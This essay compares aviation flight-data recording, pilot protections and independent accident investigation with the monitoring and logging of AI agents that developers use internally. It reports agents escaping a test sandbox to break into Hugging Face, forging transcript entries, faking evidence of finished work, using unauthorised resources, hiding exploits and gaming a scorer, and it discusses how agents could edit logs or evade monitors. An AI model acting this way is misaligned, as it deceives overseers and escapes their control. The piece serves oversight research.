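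A recorder with a longer memory gives people more time to preserve a recording, but someone still has to switch the recorder off. In 2002 the NTSB asked for a requirement to do this after a reportable event, and the FAA responded with advice to airlines. In 2025 the NTSB again asked for a binding requirement, this time covering ground staff as well as the crew. Alaska Airlines has already extended the duty to dispatchers and maintenance controllers, so preserving the evidence no longer depends only on two pilots who have just handled an emergency.

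### Reading the data from ordinary flights

Investigators examine only a tiny fraction of flights. Airlines can look for problems in the rest through routine flight data monitoring, known in the United States as Flight Operational Quality Assurance (FOQA). US airlines run these programmes voluntarily. The FAA's *Flight Operational Quality Assurance* (2004), which is still active guidance, explains how the programmes work.

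First, the airline collects the data, usually from the quick access recorder. Maintenance staff remove a memory card every 3 to 20 days, or the aircraft transmits the data wirelessly after landing. Some of these recorders store more than 2,000 kinds of measurement. Even at one reading of each per second, that makes over seven million values an hour, too many for a person to read.

Software then compares the values with limits the airline has chosen. It might flag every flight on which the aircraft banked more than 45 degrees, and rate a bank of 60 degrees or more as more severe. It might also flag a descent faster than 1,000 feet a minute on the approach to landing.

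Analysts and experienced pilots check whether each flag reflects a real problem. A faulty sensor can produce an impossible reading, and an accurate reading can have a harmless explanation. For example, an aircraft may appear to drift away from the radio beam that guides it to one runway because the pilots are moving across to land on a parallel one.

The airline also combines data from many flights. For example, analysts could compare the average maximum rate of descent below 2,000 feet by airport and aircraft type. If every type descends steeply at one airport, the cause may be the approach procedure there. If only one type does, the airline might look at that aircraft or its pilots' training. The FAA found such combined data more useful than details of a single flight for tracing the root causes of systemic problems. Analysts can also plot the values for all flights, including those that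 stayed within every limit, to see whether the whole fleet is moving towards a limit.

Sometimes the flight data isn't enough to establish what happened, and someone needs to ask the crew. By then, the software has hidden the details that could identify them. A gatekeeper, normally an airline captain chosen by the pilots' association, can securely recover those details for a limited time. Nobody may follow up with an individual pilot unless the gatekeeper agrees. The Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association (AOPA) describes the gatekeeper as the only person who can see the identifying information. After any follow-up, the airline may change its training or procedures, then use later flights to check whether the change worked.

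Flight recorders in business aviation stored evidence of a dangerous habit for years, but the industry looked for it only after a fatal crash. In May 2014 a Gulfstream jet crashed at Bedford, Massachusetts, killing all seven people aboard, after its pilots tried to take off with the flight controls locked. The jet's quick access recorder showed that they had skipped a complete check of the controls before 98% of their previous 175 take-offs. The National Business Aviation Association, a trade body, then had analysts search routine monitoring data from about 144,000 flights by other business aircraft. They found that other crews had the same habit, doing only part of the check on nearly 16% of flights and omitting it on about 2%.

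### Protection for pilots, and its limits

Pilots had reason to distrust a system that recorded their mistakes. After the FAA began a trial of routine monitoring in 1995, airlines and pilots' associations supported the idea but said they would stop participating unless regulations protected them from enforcement. In 2000, Congress told the FAA to propose such protection. The FAA's draft barred "punitive" use of the data but allowed "remedial" enforcement, and most commenters objected strongly to this distinction. The agency dropped the distinction in *Flight Operational Quality Assurance Program* (2001), the rule that created 14 CFR 13.401.

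Under that section, the FAA will not use data from an approved programme in an enforcement action against the airline or its employees, except for criminal or deliberate acts. In return, the airline must follow an FAA-approved plan, supply combined data and report the corrections it makes. Data from individual flights stay with the airline. The FAA can withdraw its approval if the airline leaves a known hazard uncorrected, and it can still act on evidence from other sources. If the combined data suggest a problem at one airport, inspectors can go there and act on what they see.

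Other protections cover people who report problems. Pilots and others can report mistakes and hazards to NASA, which removes their names before sharing the information. FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* rule, 14 CFR 91.25, bars the FAA from using these reports for enforcement, except for information about accidents or crimes. Under a related FAA policy, a pilot who files a report within ten days of an unintentional violation can usually avoid a fine or suspension, even if the FAA learns of the violation some other way. A federal statute, 49 USC 44735 (reproduced by CustomsMobile), limits the disclosure of voluntary safety reports and routine monitoring data. FAA's *Designation of Flight Operational Quality Assurance Information as Protected from Public Disclosure* (2022) similarly protects monitoring data that the FAA receives.

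These rules have not ended the dispute. Research for the FAA's Office of Aerospace Medicine found that pilots' fear of misuse was one of the main barriers to voluntary programmes. Thirty-seven commenters on the proposed 25-hour voice recorder also raised privacy concerns. Pilots' unions warned of leaks, discipline and criminal prosecution. One union and several individuals argued that crews will speak less freely if they expect employers to misread their conversations, and that this could cause accidents because pilots catch each other's errors by talking. A longer recording also includes earlier flights unrelated to the event.

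The FAA replied that it may not use voice recordings to fine pilots or act against their licences, and that it knew of no case in which it had misused one. But it added that it has no authority over what an airline does with a recording. According to AOPA, however, federal law forbids both airlines and the FAA to use recorder data for discipline. If the FAA is right about its powers, a pilot's protection from an employer probably depends more on the union's agreement with the airline than on the agency, so the FAA's reply leaves the objection about employers largely unanswered. The claim that crews would talk less is plausible, but the FAA's summary of the comments cites no measurement of it.

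During the Flight 1282 investigation, some Boeing workers told the NTSB that they feared reprisals or being seen as troublemakers if they spoke up. The NTSB noted that this could deter anyone who knew more about the door plug. It planned to survey the workforce to find out how widespread the problem was, but dropped the survey after a seven-week strike because the answers would no longer have reflected conditions when the aircraft was built. With no removal record and no witness, investigators have not established who opened the plug.

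### Aircraft that are still experimental

The nearest aviation equivalent to an unreleased AI model is a prototype aircraft, and Stix and colleagues included experimental aircraft in their survey of other industries. Before a US manufacturer can fly a prototype, it must get a special airworthiness certificate in the experimental category from the FAA. In its application, it states the purpose of the flights, how many it expects to make or how long they will take, and where they will happen.

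The certificate allows flights only for its stated purpose, such as research or showing that the design meets the regulations. Under 14 CFR 91.319, the aircraft may not carry passengers or cargo for payment. It must stay in an assigned area until its operator has shown that it is controllable at all normal speeds and in all normal manoeuvres, and has no hazardous characteristics. Test areas are over open water or thinly populated land with little air traffic. The FAA also usually limits the people aboard to those needed for the flight.

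Test flights extend an aircraft's permitted limits in small steps. Engineers predict how the aircraft will behave at a certain speed, the crew flies at that speed, and the engineers compare the measurements with the prediction before they approve a faster flight. The prototype carries many more sensors than an aircraft in service, and it can transmit readings to a control room, where engineers watch them and can tell the crew to stop. To use the results for certification, the manufacturer must report how it calibrated the test instruments, and the FAA can make its own flights to check that report.

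A manufacturer with this kind of certificate may not use the prototype to fly its executives to meetings. AI developers do something comparable to that banned use when they give an unreleased model everyday coding work. They could copy the aviation rule by approving each new model only for named tasks, users and systems, and extending the list as test results came in. The assigned test area is harder to copy, because an empty desert keeps most of the danger away from the public, while an agent that escapes a sandbox through a network connection can do damage anywhere that connection leads.

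### Why the investigators are independent

After an accident, the airline, the manufacturer and the regulator may all have made mistakes, and each would prefer that someone else be found at fault. In its report *In-flight structural failure, Alaska Airlines flight 1282*, the NTSB blamed Boeing's failure to provide adequate training, guidance and oversight, and found that the FAA's ineffective inspections and audits had contributed. If the FAA had led the investigation, it would have had to fault itself. The NTSB issued eight new recommendations to Boeing and eleven to the FAA, including that the FAA keep its inspection and audit records for longer than five years. Older records would have been useful in this case because Boeing's trouble with its removal procedure went back at least ten years.

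A 1974 law separated the NTSB from the Department of Transportation, which contains the FAA. The president appoints the board's five members with the Senate's consent, and no more than three may belong to the same party. The board can issue subpoenas, but it doesn't write safety regulations or impose fines, so it has no rules of its own to defend. No one can use its accident reports as evidence in a lawsuit for damages.

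The NTSB still depends on the companies it investigates for technical help, as it did with Boeing's engineers on flight 1282. This is a weakness because a manufacturer knows its aircraft better than any outsider and could steer the analysis. The board limits the risk by keeping control of the questions, evidence and conclusions. The NTSB withdrew Boeing's access to investigative information in June 2024, after a Boeing executive gave reporters unreleased details of the investigation.

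The drawback of the board's independence is that it can recommend a change but can't order one. Its call for 25-hour recorders in new aircraft became law only after Congress intervened, more than five years later. An outside investigator of an AI incident has even less power. METR, which investigated the July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face, can't subpoena OpenAI.

### What carries over to AI agents

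The clearest lesson from the voice recorder is that a record has to last longer than it takes someone to discover the event and stop the deletion. Two-hour recordings have proved too short, even though pilots often know at once that something has gone wrong. Given the 72-day delay in the Philadelphia police case, an AI developer should probably keep records for months. It could also suspend deletion automatically at the first alert or complaint, rather than rely on an engineer to remember.

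Routine monitoring would suit AI developers as well. They could count how often agents try a forbidden action, weaken a test or work around a refusal, and compare the rates between models and kinds of task. This might reveal a slow deterioration that a single transcript would not show. A gatekeeper could let analysts study these sessions without seeing which employee started each one. Protected reporting could encourage engineers to admit that they had given an agent too much access.

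This protection is meant for honest mistakes. Section 13.401 makes an exception for criminal or deliberate acts, and an employee who uses a model to steal its weights is acting deliberately. Because the gatekeeper could otherwise end up protecting that employee, a developer would need a separate way for security investigators to identify the person quickly, with a record of who authorised the identification.

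Automatic detection is much harder with agents than with aircraft. An aircraft has a fixed list of sensors, and a bank of 45 degrees is the same measurement on every flight. An agent's actions are open-ended. Deleting a file may be the purpose of one job and sabotage in another, and an agent can write a new program to do something that no monitor has a category for. Monitoring software therefore has to interpret an action before it can judge whether the action crossed a limit. Trends are also less reliable, because tasks differ more than flights do and developers replace their models every few months. A fall in alerts could mean that the new model behaves better, that employees have given it easier work, or that it is better at avoiding the monitor.

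The agent may also be able to alter its own logs. A pilot can pull the flight recorder's circuit breaker, but this stops the whole recording and leaves an obvious gap. An agent with permission to change the logging system could delete a few lines and leave the rest looking complete. As with the door records at Seabrook, a second record would expose the deletion only if the agent could not edit that record too.

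## Proposals of 2025 and what outside reviews found developers doing

Regulators developed the nuclear and aviation rules over decades, often after accidents. Two proposals on AI developers' internal use of their own systems appeared in April 2025. Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, wanted each company to set up a new team and a new board. A former OpenAI employee made a more modest proposal, that companies log everything, analyse the logs and follow up on whatever looks wrong. Neither proposal had much evidence about what companies were already doing. More evidence came from a survey later in 2025 and an outside review of four companies in early 2026.

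### Apollo's team and board

Stix and colleagues start with the safety policies that leading developers already publish, in which each company names dangerous capabilities and promises particular safeguards if tests find them. Companies mostly applied these policies before a public release. Stix and colleagues want the tests done before employees start using a model, giving priority to tests for scheming, in which an AI system covertly pursues goals that its developers don't share. A scheming model could deliberately do badly on a test for, say, knowledge of biological weapons, so reassuring results on other tests mean little until the company has checked for scheming.

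An Internal Deployment Team of technical and governance staff would run these tests, restrict the model based on the results and report to an Internal Deployment Overseeing Board. The board would decide whether anyone in the company may use the model, and could first ask for more tests or consult outside experts. If it approved, it would write an internal usage policy on who may use the model, for what purposes and under what conditions, before the team opened access.

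The usage policy would have tiers. Security researchers with clearance might get full access, while product and sales staff might get limited access or none. AI systems would need permission too, since one agent may call on another. To enforce the tiers, Stix and colleagues suggest access tokens that expire, limits on the number of requests, separate networks and audit logs. They also suggest limiting the share of critical code a model may write on its own, and requiring strict review and authorisation before anyone uses that code.

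This last measure, requiring someone to authorise changes to critical code, might have stopped the job in the Astra case of October 2026, provided the company had classed the monitor as critical. Tiered access alone would not have stopped it, because the engineer was presumably entitled to use the model and moving a program between codebases is ordinary work.

Once employees were using the model, the board could review usage daily for broad patterns and audit permissions regularly, especially after a near miss. Software would flag unusual access and lock out accounts that broke the policy. Stix and colleagues want rigorous "bookkeeping" throughout, so that a later reviewer has an audit trail. That reviewer could be an outside expert or a resident inspector like those at nuclear plants. The proposal leaves the details of oversight to future research, so a company following it would still have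 to decide what each entry should contain, how long to keep it and who may change it.

The board is the weakest part of the design. Stix and colleagues prefer outside experts to employees because outsiders have fewer conflicts of interest. But the company would appoint them, and Stix and colleagues concede that it might overrule or disband the board, citing the fate of an earlier board at OpenAI. Outside experts are also unlikely to read usage data every day, so they would probably rely on summaries from the team that ran the tests and set the restrictions. A team that has misjudged a model may not notice its mistake from its own summary. As an alternative, Stix and colleagues suggest filling the board with government officials once models become a national security concern. This would make the board more independent of the company but give officials a great deal of power over private research.

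Stix and colleagues also count it as an advantage that companies need not act until a model crosses a set threshold. This is a drawback for record-keeping, because a developer that starts logging only at the threshold cannot review what the model did earlier, and may have lost any evidence that the threshold was in the wrong place.

### What Apollo took from pathogen laboratories

Apollo's survey of other industries drew mainly on the US rules for laboratories that hold dangerous pathogens and toxins, such as Ebola virus and the anthrax bacterium (42 CFR Part 73). As Stix and colleagues describe them, a laboratory must get a certificate of registration from the Department of Health and Human Services before it may possess or use any of these agents, whether or not it intends to sell anything. The application must include a biosafety plan, an incident response plan, and a security plan covering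 physical security, inventory control and information systems. The Attorney General also carries out a security risk assessment of the applicant.

Apollo's version replaces the security and biosafety plans with tests, restrictions and review procedures that a company sets up before using a system internally. It replaces the incident response plan with a "disaster resilience plan", which the company would draw up with the government in case the other safeguards fail.

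The proposed limits on who may use a model are based partly on the rules for new chemicals. A manufacturer that wants to test-market a new substance must tell the Environmental Protection Agency the maximum number of people who may receive it. A manufacturer that is only researching a substance must assess the health risks and notify anyone who may come into contact with it, including employees. Similarly, Stix and colleagues propose giving employees a document describing a model's capabilities and safety testing before they use it.

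Apollo's main proposal has no equivalent of the government certificate and leaves the decision to a board that the company appoints. Stix and colleagues accept that government intervention may become necessary, but put it outside their scope. They instead suggest a voluntary bargain in which a company tells the government about its internal models in exchange for help with energy supplies or physical security. This might attract companies that need power for their data centres. But a developer could turn down the bargain and keep its model, whereas the pathogen rules bar a laboratory from keeping a pathogen unless it complies.

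Inventory control also works differently for pathogens than for uranium. A thief needs only a trace of a bacterial culture, because he can grow more, so the vial count may still be correct after a theft. Model weights can likewise be stolen without changing the count, because a thief can copy them. A list of where each copy is and who has had access to it would therefore be more useful to an AI developer than a check that quantities add up.

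### Adler's minimum

In *AI companies’ unmonitored internal AI use poses serious risks*, published on 4 April in his newsletter *Clear-Eyed AI*, Adler (2025) asked companies to log all internal use of their most advanced models, analyse the logs for signs of problems such as scheming, and follow up on worrying patterns. The analysis could happen after the fact, but he thought companies would probably soon need to run every internal use inside a control system that could intervene in the most urgent cases as they happened.

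His main reason was that companies used unreleased models to write security-critical code and analyse the results of safety tests, so a model might help write the code that keeps it inside the company's computers. This reason applies even if the company fully trusts its employees. Adler also discussed why some companies might be reluctant to monitor everything, and what they could do in the meantime.

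Adler compared AI companies with car manufacturers and biology laboratories. A manufacturer can drive a faulty prototype on its own grounds without endangering the public, but a pathogen can leak from the laboratory studying it. One reader objected that aircraft would be a better comparison, because engineers can test components indoors but must eventually fly the whole machine, which can damage its surroundings. Adler replied that he also wanted to convey that a breach of containment might be impossible to repair.

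His reply defends the comparison well but weakens the case for his minimum. If a breach is irreparable, analysing logs the next day is too late to stop it, and the company needs the stronger system. Later analysis is more useful for the many smaller failures that a company can still correct. The same reader agreed with Adler about one of these, writing that AI systems had already removed essential features while improving code, so it would be no surprise if some security checks disappeared. Eighteen months later, the Astra agent removed a monitor in much the same way.

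The evidence that companies weren't monitoring internal use was weak. Adler relied on a review of public materials and told readers to assume that a company lacked visibility into this use unless it said otherwise. That is a prudent assumption for an outsider, but a company may monitor its employees' sessions without announcing it. Stix and colleagues cited Adler for the same point, so the two proposals are not independent evidence.

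### What five companies said in 2025

The Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group concerned with the risks of advanced technology, surveyed AI companies, and OpenAI, xAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the Chinese developer Z.ai responded. The institute asked which safeguards on a list they required for "broad internal deployments of frontier AI models". The option on record-keeping was to log everything employees send to a model and everything it returns, and to keep those logs for 30 days or more.

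Only one company, apparently Anthropic, ticked the logging option. It also restricted helpful-only models to staff who applied with a legitimate research need, and gave them access for a limited time. Another company ticked the same restriction and safeguards against misuse while the model is running, but not logging. One answer, apparently Google DeepMind's, described a "nuanced rigorous approach" that depended on the product and the type of harm. OpenAI referred to its published framework, which requires additional safeguards during development for models at or approaching its "Critical" level of capability, and said it had no models at that level.

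The Future of Life Institute also listed analysing all internal interactions for abnormal activity as an option, which is close to what Adler had proposed, but none of the companies selected it.

The other four companies may still have kept logs. The question was about requirements, and a company may log sessions without a rule requiring it. A company that logged everything but deleted the logs after two weeks could not have ticked the box either. The answers are also self-reported. And 30 days is a low standard, less than half the delay in the Philadelphia police case.

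Other answers suggest practice varied widely. One company had no formal risk management requirements for internal deployment, while another required the same effort as for external deployment. The Future of Life Institute also asked when outside safety testers had finished their work. One company said before broad internal deployment, and another said after. A third had, before broad internal deployment, completed the outside tests for scheming, hacking ability and situational awareness (roughly, a model's grasp of its own circumstances).

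### METR's review and its terms

Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let outsiders examine much more for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). The assessment ran from 16 February to 16 March 2026. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought. Each also shared non-public information about what the models could do, how the company used and monitored AI internally, and how fast it was progressing.

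METR combined this with its own tests. Its *Progress Report* (2026) lists six benchmarks and eight open-ended tasks. The tasks ranged from hacking METR's infrastructure to working out how to mimic sunlight. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the company decided which of its non-public information METR could disclose. METR then wrote the public report, published on 19 May. The exercise assessed companies rather than individual models and was designed to be repeated regularly. This approach suits internal use, because a review tied to a public release can come months after employees start using a model.

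METR did not need the companies' approval for the public report, though it had needed such approval in some earlier arrangements. But a company could withdraw from the review without public notice until it approved the use of its non-public information. It could also redact or anonymise that information, and METR disclosed only the redactions it judged highly relevant to the conclusions. The companies saw a draft a week before publication, and METR made minor edits in response to their comments.

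METR acknowledges pressures on its own judgement. It says it depends on good relations with the companies and sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. It also tried not to invite comparisons between companies. METR stands by its conclusions and says the companies redacted nothing important to those conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise. According to METR's *Featured Research*, it takes no payment for its risk assessments, though some developers have given it access to models and tokens (credit for using them).

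These terms make the report better evidence about the four companies as a group than about any one of them. Companies could also withdraw silently, which a nuclear plant cannot do in an NRC inspection, so readers can't tell whether a fifth company took part and then left.

Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) describes a later METR review, which drew on about 11 weeks of Anthropic's internal data, from mid-August to late October, and on interviews with employees. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, but in this review too, redactions by Anthropic limited how METR could communicate more detailed estimates.

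### Permissions and human review

Meyers (2026), who heads the law firm Akerman, reports in *A CEO Perspective on METR’s Frontier AI Risk Findings* that agents at the four companies typically had about the same permissions as the person who started them. According to Meyers, METR saw none of the four impose strict, universal limits on agents' permissions or require human review. One company did give its agents separate login credentials with tailored access limits.

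Separate credentials also make access logs clearer. If an agent uses an employee's account, the log may contain the same entry whether the employee or the agent opened a file, and a reviewer has to match times against the transcript to tell which. If the agent has its own credential, the log shows which of them opened the file. The company can also withdraw the agent's access without locking out the employee.

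Some employees reviewed the agents' work even though no universal rule required it. Secure AI Now's *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving* (2026), from an advocacy newsletter that wants Congress to make such assessments compulsory, includes the companies' own descriptions. Anthropic reported that its researchers had shifted from writing code towards reviewing and directing agents. Google reported using AI assistance in "almost all work that involves writing code". Without a general requirement for review, much depends on how carefully each employee checks what an agent has done.

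Employees have good reason to want fewer interruptions. In a related METR survey of people who work with advanced agents, about 40% said they let agents run commands without restriction for low-stakes work, according to Meyers. That figure doesn't measure practice at the four companies, and it depends on what each person considers low-stakes. The jobs that led to OpenAI's two incidents in October 2026, repairing a testing system and moving a program, might well have seemed low-stakes to the people who assigned them.

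METR documented 44 incidents in which agents went beyond their instructions, deceived people or both. One agent presented a fake screenshot of a web application as evidence that it had finished the job. Another used up its computing budget, then found and used unauthorised resources while acknowledging in its reasoning that this broke its instructions. A third designed an exploit that would disable itself after running, to hide what it had done. Meyers reports that more than half of the incidents involved both overreach and active deception.

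METR collected the 44 incidents from public reports, its own tests and private reports from companies. The count therefore depends partly on what companies noticed and chose to share, and it doesn't measure how often agents misbehave. On the hardest tasks in METR's evaluations, 16% of successful runs involved cheating, according to Secure AI Now. These were tests rather than ordinary work, but the result gives companies a reason to check an agent's claims of success.

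Monitoring made up for some of the missing human review. One company reported that its monitors caught over 80% of harmful actions across a range of scenarios, and another reported that its monitoring consistently outperformed reports from employees. According to Meyers, METR judged that routine monitoring could have caught all 44 incidents. METR also found that monitoring systems varied in quality and could fail against an agent that tried to defeat them. None of the agents in the 44 incidents had tried to do so.

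METR expected chain-of-thought monitoring to work for the time being, because the most advanced models still relied on readable reasoning for hard tasks. But two companies had publicly reported accidentally training models on their chains of thought, according to Meyers, and even a little of this might teach a model to leave out admissions of misconduct. Outside researchers also have no systematic access to the transcripts that monitors flag, so they cannot check a company's conclusions.

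METR's overall question was whether internal agents could start a "rogue deployment", its term for a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that they plausibly could start a small one, but could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation or kept one going against a determined effort to shut it down. METR expected agents to become better at this within months. The reassuring part of the conclusion assumes that the company has started an investigation. Investigators need something to alert them to a problem, and records that show which agents were running.

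Developers have since adopted much of Adler's minimum. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, describes how companies use separate AI models to review agents' transcripts after the fact, and people then examine whatever the models flag. The paper gives sabotage of safety research as an example of the behaviour that worries the companies. OpenAI and Anthropic have both described such systems.

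### Google's plans, Meta's exposed data and the cost of logging

Google DeepMind published a roadmap in June 2026 for monitoring its internal agents, which write code and act on internal systems. *We Can’t Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here’s What It Will Take* (Srikumar and Nguyen, 2026) quotes the roadmap's warning that "it will take increasingly costly measures to contain and oversee them". Because the roadmap is a plan, it is weak evidence of how much monitoring was already in place.

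Srikumar and Nguyen also report that in March 2026 an internal agent at Meta exposed sensitive user and company data for two hours before Meta caught it. Their brief account leaves out whether a monitor or an employee noticed the exposure, which other developers would need to know to learn from the incident.

Srikumar and Nguyen also doubt that organisations can realistically log everything their agents do. Their main example is a bank that uses agents to sign up new clients. They argue that storing and processing every reasoning step and tool call would be impractical, and that several companies would hold parts of the data. They recommend keeping less detailed logs and monitoring high-stakes work more heavily. They point out that network security engineers learned to sample traffic, for instance by logging one packet in a thousand.

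Sampling works well for estimating how often agents do something, but badly for reconstructing a single event. If a developer kept records of a random one in a thousand of its agents' actions, it would have a 0.1% chance of having a record of any particular deletion. Lighter monitoring of low-stakes work also has drawbacks, as the October 2026 cases suggest.

AI developers are better placed than a bank to keep full transcripts, since they run the models themselves and presumably hold more of the data in one place. Analyzing the transcripts is harder to afford, but Anthropic has shown one way to cut the cost. Its real-time checks for policy violations in model outputs originally added 23% to computing costs. Srikumar and Nguyen report that Anthropic cut this to about 1% by running a light check on all traffic and a more expensive one only on what the light check flagged. A developer could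 do the same with internal transcripts, storing all of them and running the expensive analysis only on suspicious ones.

People still have to judge the alerts that remain. In cybersecurity, analysts receive thousands of alerts a day, many of them false, and routinely miss important ones. Srikumar and Nguyen also consider the objection that companies should rely on sandboxes and limits on what agents can do instead of monitoring them. They reply that such limits only help against failures somebody has predicted, and that monitoring is meant to catch the rest.

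After the Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026, METR called on companies to keep a systematic log of incidents and to investigate the worst ones in depth. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* (2026) reports that METR wants independent researchers to lead these investigations, or at least to review them thoroughly. The investigators would establish which safeguards were active, how the agent's reasoning developed and whether it tried to deceive anyone. METR also wants them to be able to run the models involved and analyse the training data, so that they can try to trace the behaviour back to the model's training. Transcripts aren't enough for this because they cover only what happened after training.

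## The Hugging Face and Medicare intrusions: what was recorded and when it was noticed

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack software, including an internal research model that the company never meant to release. Agents running on these models got out of the test's sealed environment and broke into Hugging Face. They left a huge amount of evidence, much of it on OpenAI's own machines, but OpenAI didn't connect its agents with the break-in until a week after it ended. Another OpenAI case involved an intrusion into an online portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government received a report 84 days later.

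### From the first note to the public reports

Most of the dates below come from OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). The "package server" was a store of software that OpenAI hosted so agents could install what they needed without open internet access.

| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent in training leaves a note on the package server, asking other agents for a missing file |
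| 26 May | Agents in training use the server to reach the internet. Around this time, an OpenAI team notices both message-board activity and forbidden internet access |
| 26 June | Agents in a hacking test gain administrator rights on the server |
| 27 June | A security tool flags a scan of the research network. Staff trace it to the test and let the run continue |
| 4–5 July | The agents' traffic brings the server down. Responders find signs of a takeover and take it offline |
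| 6–7 July | OpenAI brings a rebuilt server online and resumes the tests |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again and start a new message board |
| 10 July | An agent finds 14 Hugging Face credentials exposed online and shares them |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face, which locks them out on the 13th |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion |
| 17 July | OpenAI, as a customer, asks Hugging Face whether the intrusion affected its data |
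| 19 July | A security tool flags unusual activity, and OpenAI begins stopping the tests |
| 20 July | OpenAI links its agents to the intrusion and tells Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its role publicly |
| 26 August | OpenAI and a team of outside investigators publish their reports |

The events of May took place during training, and one of the models being trained drove the July attack. When OpenAI later reviewed one of the training runs that contributed to this model, it found that the more serious kinds of unauthorised communication between agents had become more common as the run went on. Training had also rewarded some of the cheating. If OpenAI had reviewed those records earlier, it could have learned what it was teaching the model, as well as finding out about the server.

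### Who raised the alarm

OpenAI had several chances to act before the attack. The team that noticed the message-board activity in late May apparently didn't convey its significance, since the leaders who handled the July outage were unaware of it. On 27 June, the people who answered the alert established that agents in the hacking test were using the package server as a message board and as a way into the network, but the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) counts this alert among several signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on.

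OpenAI responded more strongly to the outage on 4 July. It revoked the agents' credentials, closed the flaw they had used and rebuilt the server, but it did not change the agents' behaviour. They were on the internet again within 47 hours of the new server coming online.

OpenAI already had monitors that read models' chains of thought, and ran them on many training runs and most internal coding work. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) confirms that these monitors did not run on the tests. The tests also lacked the standing instructions and the automatic reviewer that OpenAI uses to restrain agents in its products. OpenAI had deliberately removed some safeguards to measure the models' full capabilities. That is a reason to switch off a filter that blocks hacking, but it is not a reason to switch off a monitor that doesn't intervene.

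The alert on 19 July came from a conventional security tool that detected unusual activity by accounts linked to the package server. By then the agents were attacking OpenAI's own infrastructure, which was not part of the Hugging Face break-in. If they had not attacked OpenAI's systems that day, the company might have taken even longer to learn what had happened the week before.

As at Seabrook, comparing two separately kept records revealed something that one alone had not: OpenAI made the link by comparing its records with Hugging Face's. On 20 July, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored in an outside account, and contacted the company. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials during its own investigation, and had found the outside account and the name of OpenAI's server. Simon Willison, a software developer, highlights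 this in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026), which reconstructs the events from OpenAI's talk at a security conference.

### What the records contained

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes the evidence in most detail. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety research group. They had about 1,300 transcripts, including the full chains of thought. Many were millions of tokens long (tokens are the fragments of text that models process). The transcripts included approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions, so the investigators estimated those. Most transcripts were also missing a little activity, partly because the agents' virtual computers sometimes reset.

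The investigators also had a copy that OpenAI made of the main message board on 20 July. It held about 1.2 million entries, most of them fragments of files that agents had split up to share. The investigators identified about 6,000 files and 63,000 separate messages. The names on the messages were unreliable because any agent could post under any name. After one agent accidentally impersonated another, some agents began to sign their messages cryptographically, but they signed only 429 in the period under investigation.

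To check how complete the transcripts were, the investigators took 100 random messages from the board and searched them for where an agent wrote each one. They found the exact action for 93 and a likely author for six more. This suggests that the agents in the transcripts produced well over 95% of the traffic on the board. OpenAI estimated that the board held at least 95% of the unauthorised messages that agents passed through the package server. Agents also exchanged some files elsewhere, including on Hugging Face.

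At least 96 of the transcripts, about 7%, contained false entries that showed one command when the computer had run another. The agents had looked for ways to do this because they wrongly believed that the program scoring the test would read their transcripts. All the false entries that the investigators found were small, obvious trials, but the investigators could not rule out subtler ones. They found no case in which an agent had successfully changed an earlier part of its transcript.

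OpenAI's technical report is more reassuring. It says that OpenAI observed attempts to manipulate records of tool use, but that none affected the logs its scoring programs or monitors use. The two accounts conflict unless those logs are different from the transcripts that OpenAI gave the investigators.

Server and network logs provided a separate check, but many of the agents shared one set of credentials for the package server, so an entry under that account could not by itself identify the agent responsible. Hugging Face's logs covered its side of the break-in. Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, compares Hugging Face's first notice, which reported access to limited internal datasets and service credentials, with the detailed timeline it published on 27 July. By then, Hugging Face had recovered about 17,600 agent actions spanning roughly four and a half days.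 It found no bulk extraction in the logs it reviewed, but Dubach cautions that this does not prove that nothing left its systems.

### What the agents were trying to do

OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in the July tests and meant to keep them isolated from one another. Wijk and colleagues estimate that about 1,200 used the message board between 8 and 13 July and sent over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. The internal research model ran about 95% of the agents involved, and GPT-5.6 Sol ran the rest.

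The trouble began with impossible tasks in a test called ExploitGym, which asks an agent to break into a program through a particular flaw and retrieve a hidden string of characters, the "flag". In some tasks, the flaw doesn't allow a break-in. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board.

Within hours, the agents had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task. But after reading the ExploitGym paper, they concluded that the scorer would also check how they had obtained the flag. They therefore set out to learn how the scorer worked from records of earlier tests on Hugging Face. OpenAI's version of the test made no such check, so the agents could have passed days earlier by submitting the flags they already had.

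Accounts of the agents' motive differ in emphasis. On 29 July Fortune (2026) described them as looking for answers in Hugging Face's datasets. It quoted Adrien Carreira, who had worked on Hugging Face's own report and concluded that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". OpenAI also names looking up solutions as a main motive. Wijk and colleagues put more weight on the agents' interest in the scorer. They had an AI model classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack at its busiest hour, and 97 showed this interest. But 89 also wanted solutions or other agents' transcripts, and the investigators did not have time to check the classifications carefully. The agents probably wanted both. Only their reasoning text could show this, because the same download from Hugging Face would serve either purpose.

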